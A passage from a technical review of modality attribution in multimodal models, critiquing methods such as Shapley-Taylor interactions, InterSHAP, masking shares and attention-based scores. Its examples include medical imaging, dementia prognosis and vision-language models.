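The models could still have had interactions despite this result. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 1 when the text and image both contain a certain sign, and 0 otherwise. With the 0 cases as references, the Shapley–Taylor split assigns the whole score to the interaction. EMAP gives 0.75 when both signs are present, 0.25 when one is and −0.25 when neither is, so a threshold of 0.5 still classifies every case correctly. Hessel and Lee note that independent contributions can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible yes/no functions of two yes/no inputs. The exceptions are the two that depend on whether the inputs are equal.

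### How the reference input changes the result

All these measures depend on what stands in for the missing modality. Suppose a classifier multiplies an image value x by a text value y, and both are 2 for the real input. With reference values x₀ and y₀, the Shapley–Taylor terms are (x − x₀)y₀ for the image, x₀(y − y₀) for the text and (x − x₀)(y − y₀) for the interaction:

| Image reference | Text reference | Image | Text | Interaction |
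|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The classifier treats both modalities the same way, but the image's share is 0%, 33% or 50%, and the interaction's share ranges from 33% to 100%. Each row measures something slightly different about the same prediction.

*MultiViz* includes a measure of interaction that needs no reference, the second derivative ∂²f/∂x∂y. For the product xy, it is 1 everywhere. But like other gradients, it describes only the effect of small changes in the inputs. If the classifier outputs the smaller of x and y, this derivative is zero wherever the two differ, even though a high score requires both to be high.

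Swift and colleagues measured the effect of the reference on a real model that predicts the survival of brain tumour patients from tissue images and gene activity. InterSHAP was 3.03% when they replaced a missing modality with its average, 3.51% when they used another patient's data and 12.13% when they used zeros. They attribute the 12.13% to inputs unlike any real data and advise checking other reports of high interaction for the same problem.

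The choice of zeros changed the result by nine points, more than the choice of model did. Across four ways of combining the modalities, the interaction ranged from 3.0% to 4.8%, even though one of them multiplies image and gene features. The other three predicted survival much better than the simplest but showed no more interaction. In the model with cross-attention, a patient's attention weights correlated only weakly with the interaction (r = 0.12), so attention between modalities was a poor indicator of whether the prediction depended on their combination.

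Small gains in InterSHAP therefore need checking with several references. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that a new training objective raised InterSHAP from 5.78% to 7.32% on one dataset and from 1.34% to 2.54% on another, and calls this strong evidence of richer interactions. Its models differ from those of Swift and colleagues, so the choice of reference may have a smaller effect on these results. The percentage can also rise because the modalities' separate effects shrink, even if the interaction does not grow.

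CMA uses references that resemble real inputs. Two generative models propose edits to the image and text, and CMA uses the classifier's output to search for a nearby version with a different predicted class. When a modality is missing, CMA substitutes its edited version. It then divides the change in log-odds between image and text.

The split therefore depends on what the search edits. If it changes only the text, the reference image is the same as the real one, so the image and interaction terms are zero. The classifier guides the text search at two stages and the image search at only one, and Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that this may affect the references. The method suits their test well, because only an edit to the text is likely to change the text classifier's prediction. But InterSHAP had the same hit rates without searching for edits, so this result did not require generated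 references.

The signs of the terms matter here too. Suppose the log-odds are 4 with both modalities, 4 with either one alone and −1 with neither. The modalities are redundant, and the terms are 5 for each modality and −5 for the interaction. Each term's absolute share is 33%, the same as in the second row of the table above, where the interaction is positive.

### Planted shortcuts and a commercial model

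Hasić and colleagues also tested whether attribution can detect predictions that rely on a shortcut. They trained a digit classifier on data in which a small corner marker signalled the digit 0 in 2% of inputs, and a line in the text revealed the class in another 2%. A second classifier labelled chest X-rays with reports as normal or abnormal, and a hospital marker in 6% of the images signalled "abnormal". For testing, they kept inputs where the prediction followed the shortcut even though the other evidence pointed to a different class.

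Ranking the inputs by how far their splits lay from those of a reference population removes a constant preference for one modality, so it is fairer to biased methods than the hit rate. With this ranking, input times gradient reached an AUC of 0.713 on digits and 0.460 on X-rays, where guessing would give 0.5. MM-SHAP reached 0.438 and 0.360, InterSHAP 0.985 and 1.000, and CMA 0.987 and 1.000. A biased share was therefore not always informative for screening, even after comparison with typical inputs.

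CMA's clearest advantage was locating the shortcut. The overlap between its image edits and the planted marker scored 0.97 on digits and 0.84 on X-rays, where 1 means an exact match. Input times gradient scored 0.00 on both, and InterSHAP gives no locations. Generating the edits took 45 to 71 seconds per input.

The samples were small, with at most 15 digit inputs or 10 X-ray studies in each test group. The reference populations contained only four examples of each type of shortcut. If a shortcut were common, predictions that relied on it would look typical, and the method could miss them.

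The API experiment used Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, a commercial multimodal model, and 47 published dermatology cases, each with a photograph, a description and five possible answers. CMA needed only the model's reported probabilities for the answers. From the shortest to the longest descriptions, the average text share rose from 29.8% to 52.7%, and the image share fell from 41.8% to 16.1%. The correlation between description length and text attribution was a modest 0.36. Hasić and colleagues consider the shift a correct measurement of increasing reliance on text. That is plausible, but nobody knows the true split for these cases, and a longer description also gives the search more text to edit. The experiment mainly shows that CMA works without access to a model's gradients or weights.

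In another test, they gradually corrupted one modality, and attribution moved to the other. This result is guaranteed once the image is completely blank, because the reference image is blank too. Replacing one with the other changes nothing, so all remaining attribution must go to the text.

### Unique, redundant and joint evidence

An interaction term combines several relationships between modalities. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) separates redundant, unique and synergistic information. A smile during an obviously funny joke is redundant, while a cheerful tone that contradicts the words is synergistic, because only the tone and words together convey sarcasm.

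*Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* estimates these quantities, so that

total information = redundant + unique to text + unique to image + synergistic

The information is all unique if the output copies one input, all redundant if both inputs are identical and the output copies them, and all synergistic if the output depends only on whether two random bits are equal. The estimates matched this pattern on simple artificial data of this kind.

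The study's modality share is each modality's unique information divided by the sum of both modalities' unique information. With fully redundant inputs or a pure interaction, neither modality has unique information, so the share is undefined (0 / 0).

The same problem affects one of the study's own checks, which adds two independent random inputs with the same distribution and reports a share of about 50% for each. The study defines unique information as the smallest amount compatible with how each input relates to the output. Here both inputs relate to the output in the same way, so that amount is zero for each, and the reported 50% is probably a ratio of two small estimation errors. On visual questions, the study reports text shares of 54% to 61% for four models, but these percentages leave out whatever the models learned from redundancy and synergy.

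Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, trained a mixture-of-experts model with one expert for each modality's unique evidence, one for synergy and one for redundancy. The model combines the experts' predictions with learned weights. They used a relevance map based on Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method to find important words and image patches.

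Kim and colleagues masked the top 5% to 30% of features and measured how much performance fell on film genres, app screens and hateful tweets. Masking high-scoring features reduced performance more than masking random ones, and they chose the gradient-and-attention map because it gave the most faithful results in their masking experiments. These results support the map's ranking of features. However, they masked the same percentage of features within each modality, so the test provides no evidence about modality shares.

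The mixture-of-experts model lost more performance than an ordinary transformer, which Kim and colleagues interpret as a sign that its explanations are more faithful. The model could also be more sensitive to missing features. Comparing how much further each model's performance falls than it does under random masking would help to distinguish these possibilities.

They then masked pairs of features, one from each modality, choosing among pairs that their model scored as synergistic or redundant. For film genres, the F1 score was 0.679 before masking, 0.570 after masking random pairs and 0.560 after masking the most synergistic pairs. All the pairs came from the top 10% of features, so most of the loss came from removing important features, and choosing them by synergy added only about one point to the loss. For hateful tweets, the printed accuracies are 67.96% after masking random pairs and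 67.98% after masking synergistic ones, which does not support the paper's claim of larger losses on all three datasets.

Their redundancy score has a further weakness. It takes the larger of the two features' individual effects and checks whether the pair together has about the same effect:

| Effect of first feature alone | Effect of second alone | Effect of both | Redundancy score |
|---|---|---|---|
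| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The first pair is redundant. In the second pair, one feature contributes nothing, but the score is equally high. Masking pairs with high redundancy scores lowered performance more than masking random pairs did, by 2 points for film genres and about 1 for hateful tweets. However, a few strong individual features could produce the same result. Masking each feature alone would be a better check, because performance should drop only slightly when one feature of a redundant pair is masked and much more when both are.

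## Medical classifiers with images, reports and missing data

In Agarwal's pneumonia example, a doctor believes the X-ray confirmed a diagnosis that the system had taken entirely from the clinical note. A modality share that wrongly credits the X-ray with half of the prediction could give the same impression, and a mistake in the note would go unnoticed.

Misleading text can easily change a model's answer. The benchmark *MC-CXR* (2026) tested ten vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. When preliminary notes were rewritten to suggest a wrong answer, the models reversed, on average, 78.1% of the decisions they had got right from the X-ray alone. They reversed 60.9% when given misleading earlier reports and 45.6% when given misleading reasons for the examination.

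### Reports and images from the wrong patient

In *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025) asked six open models whether chest X-rays were abnormal (10,000 images from the MIMIC-CXR collection) and whether retinal scans showed glaucoma (2,000 images from FairVLMed). Each prompt included the patient's report or clinical notes. The researchers then replaced either the text or the image with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis, and kept the original patient's diagnosis as the correct answer.

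The negative flip rate is the share of predictions that change from right to wrong. For chest X-rays, swapping the text produced a rate above 0.75 for Qwen-2 VL, while swapping the image had little effect on most models. Many models still worked with text alone but did much worse with images alone. Med-LLaVA, one of the two models trained on medical data, had a smaller gap.

After text swaps, several models did far worse than guessing, as one would expect from models that follow the report. If such a model is right for 80% of patients in each group, it will be right for only 20% after the swap, because the new report points to the opposite diagnosis. The models' confidence would not have warned a doctor about these errors. For LLaMA 3.2 and Med-LLaVA, the relationship between confidence and accuracy reversed after the swaps, so more confident answers were less often correct.

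Restrepo and colleagues also examined attention, without gradients. They set the weight on the start-of-sequence token to zero, then separated the attention weights on text tokens from those on image tokens for each word of the answer. They showed the result for one X-ray, which they described as typical. Attention to the image stayed about the same across the answer, while attention to the text varied. They took this as support for the view that images have little influence.

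That conclusion does not follow from the attention pattern. A model could give the image 60% of its attention at every word and still base its diagnosis on the image. The study reported no totals per modality across patients, so nobody can check whether they would have agreed with the effects of the swaps. The swaps are good evidence of dependence on text, but the study does not establish how accurate attention shares are, and it did not test gradient-times-attention.

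### When the report already contains the answer

A model may be able to use images even if swapping them has little effect on its answers. *ModaLens* (2026) measured how often MedGemma-27B, a medical vision-language model, changed its answer when the X-ray was replaced with one from another examination. It changed 4.26% of its answers when it also had the report and 20.94% when it did not. The questions and pairs of images were the same, so the difference comes from the report, which makes this another case of redundancy.

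Both rates probably understate how much the model uses images. The replacement image usually came from the same patient, so the correct answer may often have stayed the same. Some swaps also changed the model's answer scores but not its answer. The labels came from radiology reports, which limits what the experiment can show about whether the model read the images correctly.

*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) applied the swaps between opposite diagnoses to both proprietary and open systems, and found that in both, changing the text lowered accuracy much more than changing the image. MedGemma's accuracy, for example, fell only from 0.76 to 0.72 after image swaps.

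A change in the answer also doesn't prove that a model understood the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, separated the two by using two kinds of image swap. One replaced the X-ray with another patient's X-ray that had the same label for the finding in question, and the other used an X-ray with the opposite label. A model that reads the image should change its answer much more often in the second case. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that changed:

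| Model | Same-label swap | Opposite-label swap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

The first three models use the image, although they keep about half of their correct answers when the X-ray shows the opposite. Changing the image changes some of Mistral's answers, but the changes hardly follow the medical finding. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. A removal test that counted any change as a contribution would credit the image with a share of Mistral's output, but that share would not measure whether the model can read an X-ray.

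*MC-CXR* found a similar difference between modalities. When misleading text changed an answer, the new answer was the one the text suggested in 74.6% of cases. For misleading images it was 17.6%, so images often changed the answer to one they didn't suggest.

None of this necessarily shows in a model's accuracy. A version of MedGemma that received only the questions answered 55.3% of them correctly, more than Mistral or LLaVA-Med did with the X-rays. It reached 91.8% on a group of questions where the finding was always present, because it usually answered "yes". Lotfinia and colleagues also cite earlier work in which multimodal models were more accurate on clinical image challenges when the case descriptions contained more informative text.

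The choice of reference image can distort a test of whether a model depends on the X-ray. In the study, when a photograph of a cat or random noise replaced the X-ray, the three multimodal models that use images answered "no" to every question about a finding that they answered. Gemma often declined to answer, replying that the picture contained no chest. Such a test would make the X-ray look irrelevant whenever the correct answer was "no" and essential whenever it was "yes". The study measures dependence by changing images, so it does not evaluate attention shares or gradient-times-attention.

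### Credit for a scan that nobody took

Patients often have not had all the tests that a model was trained on. Software may then fill in a value for a missing result, and an attribution method can credit that value as if it had been measured. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, calls this phantom attribution.

A model with two inputs shows how it arises. It predicts the risk of dementia from a memory test c and a brain scan p:

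risk = 0.3 + 0.3c + 0.4 × max(p, 0)

A poor memory test is coded as c = 1 and a good one as c = −1, while a positive scan is coded as p = 1 and a negative one as p = −1. Half the training patients have each result on each test, so both averages are 0. A new patient has a poor memory test and no scan. The software could fill in the missing scan value with the average, 0, or with 0.5, an estimate based on the memory test.

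The credit also depends on the reference prediction. This can be the prediction for a patient with average inputs, where the scan adds nothing, or the average prediction over all training patients, where the scan adds 0.2 because it adds 0.4 for half of them.

| Value filled in | Predicted risk | Scan's credit, average inputs as reference | Scan's credit, average prediction as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
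| 0 (average) | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 (estimated) | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0 |

The memory test's credit is 0.3 in every case, so a scan with a credit of +0.2 or −0.2 gets 40% of the absolute total, even though nobody took the scan. With the estimated value, the +0.2 is evidence from the memory test, counted a second time as evidence from the scan. With the average value, a doctor could mistake the −0.2 for a reassuring scan result.

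Kamalov measured phantom attribution in a small transformer that predicts whether mild cognitive impairment will become Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. The model represented each of six modalities as one token: MRI, an amyloid PET scan, spinal fluid, genotype, cognitive tests and demographics. The main experiment used 307 participants with complete data, 91 of whom developed the disease. Kamalov hid every combination of the first four modalities, 15 in all, and computed Shapley values, which are removal-based scores, for whole modalities. The study did not test attention shares or gradient-times-attention, even though the model is a transformer.

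It compared five ways of handling missing data. Multiple imputation predicts the missing values from the observed ones and averages over 20 versions. The indicator method fills in averages and adds a flag that says the modality is missing. The last two methods replace the missing token with a learned placeholder or leave it out of the sequence. Besides the AUC, the table gives the share of absolute attribution that went to missing modalities:

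| Method | AUC | Phantom share, average inputs as reference | Phantom share, average prediction as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in averages | 0.881 | 0% | 17.8% |
| Multiple imputation | 0.892 | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Averages with an indicator | 0.897 | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Placeholder token | 0.893 | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Token left out | 0.895 | 19.0% | 13.1% |

The 0%, like the zero in the example, arises because the filled-in value is identical to the reference. Kamalov therefore recommends the average prediction as the default reference. With that reference, the indicator method still has the lowest phantom share, but its share does not differ significantly from the shares obtained by using the placeholder or leaving the token out.

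If the six modalities had received equal credit, the missing ones would have had about 36% on average, so the observed modalities did receive more than an equal share. The phantom share grew as more modalities were missing, and was between 28% and 45% with all four hidden. Amyloid PET received the most phantom credit and was also the modality most often missing for patients in this dataset.

A token missing from the sequence can still receive credit. Kamalov suggests that a missing test can itself be informative, since the reasons for skipping it may be related to the disease. That can happen in practice, but these models learned from participants with complete data, and training hid modalities at random. I think it is more likely that the model learned to infer the missing result from the remaining ones, as the software did in the two-input example.

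The description of the calculation is also inconsistent. In it, the method's own substitute replaces any modality left out of a Shapley combination. A missing modality already consists of that substitute, so leaving it out would change nothing and its credit would always be zero. The reported shares must therefore come from comparisons with the two references. Assigning credit only to observed modalities would remove phantom attribution by definition, but it would also hide any effect that the absence of a test has on the model's output.

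### From phantom credit to a written report

Kamalov also had four language models write short reports for doctors from the attribution tables. Three were open Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, and the fourth was Claude Sonnet 5.5. When the prompt did not list the missing modalities, the open models mentioned a missing modality as missing in only 48% of cases. Listing them raised this to 88% and reduced the share of claims about modalities that used a missing one as evidence from 2.1% to 0.1%. In one of 50 reports that a physician checked, the model had treated the missing MRI, PET, spinal fluid and genotype results as reassuring negative findings.

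Phantom attribution made such claims more likely. The study reports that the odds doubled when the phantom share went from 0% to 100%, so an increase of ten percentage points would raise them by only about 7%. The number of missing modalities mattered more, since each additional one multiplied the odds by 2.4.

Advice about further tests was less reliable. Because the participants had complete data, Kamalov could restore a hidden result and see whether the prediction changed by at least ten percentage points. Restoring the PET scan changed it by that much in 26% to 43% of cases, depending on how the model handled missing data. Before any checking, the open models' statements about whether a missing test would change the assessment were right in only 27% to 41% of cases. Their statements usually exaggerated the value of another test, while Claude's more often dismissed it. Some reports described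 a PET scan as unlikely to matter because its contribution was small, but that contribution came from a substitute for the missing scan.

The most effective correction was to compare each claim with the restored prediction and return wrong claims to the language model for revision. Accuracy rose to 69% for the open models and 99.9% for Claude. This works in an experiment because the hidden results are available. For a real patient, the software would have to try several possible test results and report how much the prediction varies. The correction also leaves the phantom credit in the attribution table.

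Telling models to name missing data sometimes led them to report a modality as missing when none was. The open models made this error in 3.0% of their reports on cases with no missing modality. It never occurred when the models filled in a template with a field for missing data.

### Measuring contribution by masking parts of the input

Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025), in *What are You Looking at?*, proposed a share based on masking. They mask one part of the input at a time, such as a square of an image, a word or an entry in a table, and record the absolute change in the model's outputs. For modality i, the share is

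m_i = D_i / Σ_j D_j, where D_i = average over patients of Σ_l |p − p_(i,l)|

Here p is the output for the full input and p_(i,l) is the output with part l of modality i masked. The changes are added up over all outputs. Masked squares take the average value of the image, and masked numbers in a table take the average over the dataset.

The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any architecture. Gapp and colleagues tested it on 3,677 chest X-rays with reports, 16,266 retinal photographs with patient data, and 444 CT scans of head and neck tumours with patient data. Their models combined an image encoder, either a convolutional network (ResNet) or a ViT, with a network for text or tables. The MLP models in the table use a simple feed-forward network for this, and the LLaMA models use a language model joined to the image encoder by cross-attention. The first number is always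 the image's share:

| Model | X-ray and report | Retinal photograph and table | CT scan and table |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet and LLaMA | 18:82 | – | – |
| ViT and LLaMA | 13:87 | – | – |
| ResNet and MLP | 59:41 | 92:8 | 65:35 |
| ViT and MLP | 2:98 | 67:33 | 0:100 |

The ViT and MLP model made almost no use of the X-rays and none of the CT scans, which Gapp and colleagues call a unimodal collapse. On the CT task, the model probably lost useful information this way, because a ViT given only the scans ranked patients by time to relapse better than the combined model did, with a score of 0.678 against 0.605, where 0.5 is chance.

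Low use of the X-rays is harder to call a failure, because a network that received only the reports reached an AUC of 0.921, while image-only models reached at most 0.677. The combined model with a 59% image share scored 0.892, so adding the image did not help there. The lopsided ViT and LLaMA model had the best result, 0.966. A low image share can mean that a model misses useful evidence in the image or that the report contains better evidence, and we can't tell which from the share alone.

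The shares also depend heavily on mask size. For the ResNet and MLP model on chest X-rays, masking one of 196 small squares or one word at a time gave 59:41. Dividing the image and the text into 16 parts each changed the dominant modality, giving 24:76 for the same model and patients. Gapp and colleagues write in the main text that larger squares make no substantial difference, but their appendix contradicts this. They recommend 16 parts for this dataset as a balanced choice, but no independent measure of the model's dependence on each modality supports that choice.

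The image's share depends on the size of the masks, partly because the method adds up absolute changes. Suppose masking the whole image changes the output by 0.3, and masking any one of its 196 squares changes it by 0.01. The changes for the squares add up to 1.96. If the text's total is 1.4, the image's share is 18% with one large mask and 58% with the small ones.

The share also covers all 14 possible findings, not only the predicted one. In one example, a model correctly detected a medical device in the chest. The word "catheter" had the largest effect of any word on that prediction but the smallest average effect over all findings. A doctor who wants to know why the model reported a device needs scores for that finding alone.

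Citing Jain and Wallace, Gapp and colleagues argue that attention and gradient methods are not sufficient to measure a modality's importance. Their experiments do not test this claim, because the researchers did not calculate modality shares from attention, gradients or the product of the two.

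## Multimodal language models: token counts and information carried between modalities

A direct test of Gapp and colleagues' claim would be to calculate each modality's share of attention in a model and then remove parts of that model's input. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this for multimodal language models in *OmniTrace*. These models are a hard case because a single image can take up hundreds of tokens, while the question may be only a few words long.

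A language model acts as a classifier when the prompt lists the possible answers and the model picks one. It predicts the answer from the final state of the prompt's last token, which serves as the class token. If the model writes out its reasoning first, every generated token has its own attention weights, and a total for the whole answer is the sum of them.

As with hateful memes, totals and averages per token can give very different results. If 576 image tokens and 24 question tokens all receive equal attention, the image's share is 96% by total and 50% by average. Determining which figure is closer to the truth requires measuring what the model depends on.

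### Attention totals on documents

Yan and colleagues used 400 questions from a dataset called MMDocRAG. Each question comes with 15 quotes from a long document, about ten text passages and five images. The score of quote j is the attention it receives from the answer:

s_j = Σ_t Σ_{i in quote j} a_t(i)

Here a_t(i) is the attention from generated token t to input position i, averaged over all heads in the last third of the layers.

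The effect of a quote was measured as the drop in the log-probability of the model's own answer, which was kept fixed, when the quote was replaced with a black image or blank tokens of the same length. Leave-one-out replaces each quote in turn. ContextCite, an existing method, hides 32 random selections of quotes and fits a linear model to the results.

In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, longer quotes received more attention. The rank correlation between a quote's score, summed over its tokens, and its number of tokens was 0.51. The effects measured by leave-one-out and ContextCite hardly depended on length, with correlations of 0.09 and 0.14. Dividing each score by the number of tokens over-corrected, changing the correlation from 0.51 to −0.60. The top-ranked quote was an image for 59% of questions with the plain sum, 11% after the division and 48% with leave-one-out. The division also made the ranking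 worse. When quotes were ranked by the plain sum, hiding the top two lowered the log-probability by 0.348 per token more than hiding two random quotes did. After the division, this difference was only 0.224.

The totals for each modality were much more accurate than one would expect from the correlation of 0.51. Images made up 74% of the quotes' tokens and received 47% of the attention, and both removal methods attributed 47–48% of the measured effect to them. On average, a text token received about three times as much attention as an image token, which made up for the smaller number of text tokens. Comparing the average attention per token in each modality would have put the images' share at only 24%.

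This is good evidence that a total can be accurate despite unequal token counts, but it covers only attention without gradients, in one model's written answers. The figures are also averages, so errors for individual questions may cancel out. Leave-one-out hides one quote at a time, so if images and passages are redundant, hiding all five images together could give a different share.

The choice of filler also affects the result. When Yan and colleagues replaced every token of a random passage with the same average vector, the log-probability fell by 1.70 per token whatever the passage contained, compared with 0.03 when they used blank tokens. They rejected the average vector as a filler for documents because the drop measures the damage done by the replacement. It would also have made text look far more important.

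### Counting the question as text

Text can take a much larger share if the total includes the question. In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) asked models to name either the visible object or the sound in short videos, choosing from a list of classes. Text tokens received 81% of the attention in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 56% in VideoLLaMA2, averaged over all layers.

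The first of these is the same model that gave 47% of its attention to images in the document test. The two results are compatible because the document shares exclude the question and other instructions. A model must read the question to know what to answer, even if all the evidence is in the video. A reported text share therefore means little without a list of which tokens count as text.

Chen and colleagues linked the high text share to the models' response to false captions. A caption that named the wrong class lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on visible objects from 76.7% to 37.8%. Replacing all the video frames with black ones lowered it only to 45.3%, since the model could often guess the object from its sound. The model clearly follows text, but these figures cannot confirm the 81% text share, because a false caption suggests a wrong answer while black frames only remove evidence.

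To compare video with audio, they excluded attention to text and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. This makes small differences between the two visible, but it hides changes in their combined weight. Suppose video gets 14% of all attention and audio 5%. After rescaling, video's share is 74%. If a longer prompt reduces the original figures to 7.5% and 2.5%, video's rescaled share is 75%, although both receive about half as much attention as before.

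After the rescaling, Qwen2.5-Omni attended more to video when the question was about the picture and more to audio when it was about the sound. The shift was larger when picture and sound did not match. Although its attention shifted toward the relevant modality, the model answered only 25% of the questions about mismatched sounds correctly. Training on matched and mismatched videos increased the shift and raised accuracy to 80%.

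### Attention sinks

Some tokens, called attention sinks, attract a lot of attention but carry little content. The token that marks the start of the sequence is a common example. The softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1, even when no token is relevant. A head can leave a token's state nearly unchanged by placing most of its attention on a sink whose value vector is close to zero.

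Here is an invented example for the one-layer classifier, with a start token that counts as text:

| Token | Attention | Projected value | Gradient-times-attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Question words | 0.10 | +3 | +0.3 |
| Image | 0.30 | +2 | +0.6 |

Text receives 70% of the attention, but the image has 67% of the total score. Multiplying by the gradient removes the attention sink, the start token, because its projected value is zero here. As with hateful memes, that zero depends on where the network stores its constants. Adding 1 to every value would give the start token a score of 0.6.

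Attention sinks also complicate removal tests. Deleting the start token and rescaling the other weights raises the logit from 0.9 to 2.25, which makes an empty token look more influential than the image.

Restrepo and colleagues removed one sink by setting the attention on the start token to zero before comparing text with images. Yan and colleagues left out the system prompt and all formatting tokens. Neither step removes sinks inside a text passage or among the image patches. Part of the 81% that Chen and colleagues measured may also have gone to sinks, since their average covers all text tokens.

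### Comparing each token with its modality's average

In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that existing attribution methods often rank words above the image patches that an answer depends on. When a model correctly counted two dogs in a photograph, two of the methods had no image patch among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Option letters, punctuation and words from the question took up much of the ranking.

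A ranking like this can occur even when the total for each modality is accurate. If 200 patches score 0.2 each and 20 words score 1 each, the top 20 tokens are all words, but the image has 40 of the total score of 60, or 67%.

Their method, VTRACE, measures each token against the average of its own modality. Let f_i be the vector that token i would add to another token's state in one head if it received all the attention. The first step subtracts the modality's average:

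f̃_i = f_i − mean of f over all input tokens of the same modality

The direct contribution of token i to a later token j is then

W_ij = mean over layers of (Σ_h a_ji f̃_i·Δ_j)⁺ / ‖Δ_j‖

The sum is over the heads h, a_ji is the attention from token j to token i, and Δ_j is the total change that attention makes to token j's state in that layer. The result is large when token j attends strongly to token i and what distinguishes token i points in the same direction as the change. The formula does not use the gradient of a class score.

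Suppose two patches contribute 10 and 12 in the direction of the change before centring. Subtracting their average gives −1 and +1, so only the second patch gets a positive score. Centring helps to find a patch that stands out, but it discards what the patches have in common. If every patch of an X-ray contributed equally to a diagnosis of pneumonia, all the centred contributions would be zero, even though the image determined the diagnosis. Centred scores therefore cannot show how much a modality contributes in total.

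VTRACE takes the split between image and text from masking instead. Let D_I, D_T and D_IT be the falls in the log-probability of the response when padding replaces the image, the text or both. The image's contribution is its Shapley value:

φ_I = (D_I + D_IT − D_T) / 2

The text's contribution φ_T is defined the same way, with I and T swapped, and the image's share is φ_I / (φ_I + φ_T). VTRACE then multiplies all image scores by one factor so that their total matches this share, which leaves the ranking of the patches unchanged.

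This takes only three extra forward passes, but like other ordinary Shapley values, the split has no separate term for interaction. It can be 50/50 whether the modalities are redundant or the model needs both.

Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE on six visual reasoning benchmarks with Qwen3-VL-8B, using deletion and insertion tests. When they ranked words and patches together, it improved on the best of seven earlier methods by an average of 7.1% for insertion and 18.0% for deletion. They also left out one part of the method at a time:

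| Version | Image only, insertion / deletion | Image and text, insertion / deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.631 / 0.327 | 0.610 / 0.187 |
| Without subtracting the average | 0.625 / 0.340 | 0.599 / 0.200 |
| Without indirect paths | 0.578 / 0.362 | 0.470 / 0.273 |
| Without matching the totals to masking | 0.631 / 0.327 | 0.602 / 0.200 |

Higher scores are better for insertion and lower scores are better for deletion. Subtracting the average and matching the totals both help a little, but the indirect paths, explained in the next part, matter most.

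These tests depend only on the order of the tokens, so they are weak evidence for any particular split. A second measure also compares the share of attribution removed with the share of the response's likelihood lost. This is closer to a test of totals, although each step can remove a mixture of words and patches. VTRACE did better on this measure too, by 18.4% for insertion and 29.6% for deletion.

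The seven earlier methods included neither Chefer and colleagues' relevance maps nor GLIMPSE, which Shen introduced in 2025. GLIMPSE applies a similar idea to generated answers by carrying gradient-weighted attention through the layers and combining it over the generated tokens. VTRACE's lead over the seven methods is therefore not evidence of how it compares with gradient-times-attention.

### Image content in text tokens

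A total per modality assumes that a score on an image token measures the image's contribution. After a few layers this may not hold, because a word's state may carry image content, as in the two-layer example, where information from a patch reached the class token through a word.

In most language models, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the order of the input limits how information moves between modalities. In the document test, the passages came first, then the images, then the question. Content could therefore move from the passages to the image tokens, but not the other way. The question tokens could pick up content from both, but the 47% figure excludes them.

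Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, separated the source of information from the position where the readout gets it. They gave Qwen3-Omni the video, sound and transcript of a television series and used it to predict the brain activity of four people watching the series. For every half second, a small trained readout received three vectors from layer 32 of the model, one each from the video, audio and transcript positions.

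They replaced the content of each modality with an average vector, in all eight combinations, and kept the number and timing of the tokens the same. From the resulting predictions they calculated Shapley values for each of the three positions. This gives nine numbers, one for each pair of original modality and position.

In the original model, 8.9% of the prediction came from one modality's information at another modality's tokens. After Ying and colleagues fine-tuned the model on brain data, this rose to 15.3%. The largest part, 7.5%, was video information at audio positions, while audio information at video positions made up 3.9%. Assigning credit by position would therefore wrongly move 7.5 points from video to audio and 3.9 points the other way, a net shift of 3.6 points towards audio.

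These percentages do not apply to a classifier that reads a single final state, which already combines information from all modalities. They also come from a task with a lot of redundancy. Video alone reached 71% of the full model's accuracy and audio alone 76%. The transcript alone had some predictive value, but removing it hardly mattered because the audio contains the same words.

When a model writes out its reasoning, image content can also reach the answer through generated words. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, an officer's cap in a photograph influenced the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct contributions ranked the cap 164th among 176 patches, the strongest single path raised it to 51st, and all paths together raised it to second. VTRACE adds up the paths with the formula

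R = γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + γ³Ŵ³ + … = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I

where Ŵ is W divided by its largest entry and γ sets the weight of longer paths. The first term contains the direct contributions, the second contains paths through one intermediate token, and so on.

The formula credits the image for content that passes through words, which a count of attention by position cannot do. But W is an average over layers and loses their order, so R can include a path that enters a word in the last layer and leaves it in the first, which is impossible in the real network. Including indirect paths greatly improved the test results, which suggests that the approximation is still useful for ranking.

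### When attention predicts the effect of removal

Attention weights can also be used to predict the effect of removing parts of the input. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, divided images into regions such as objects and blocks of text, and recorded the average attention each region received in every head of every layer. They then hid random sets of regions by blocking attention to them, and fitted one weight per head so that the weighted attention predicted the change in the log-probability of the model's reasoning. They fitted these weights on about 2,000 examples, with 32 random sets each.

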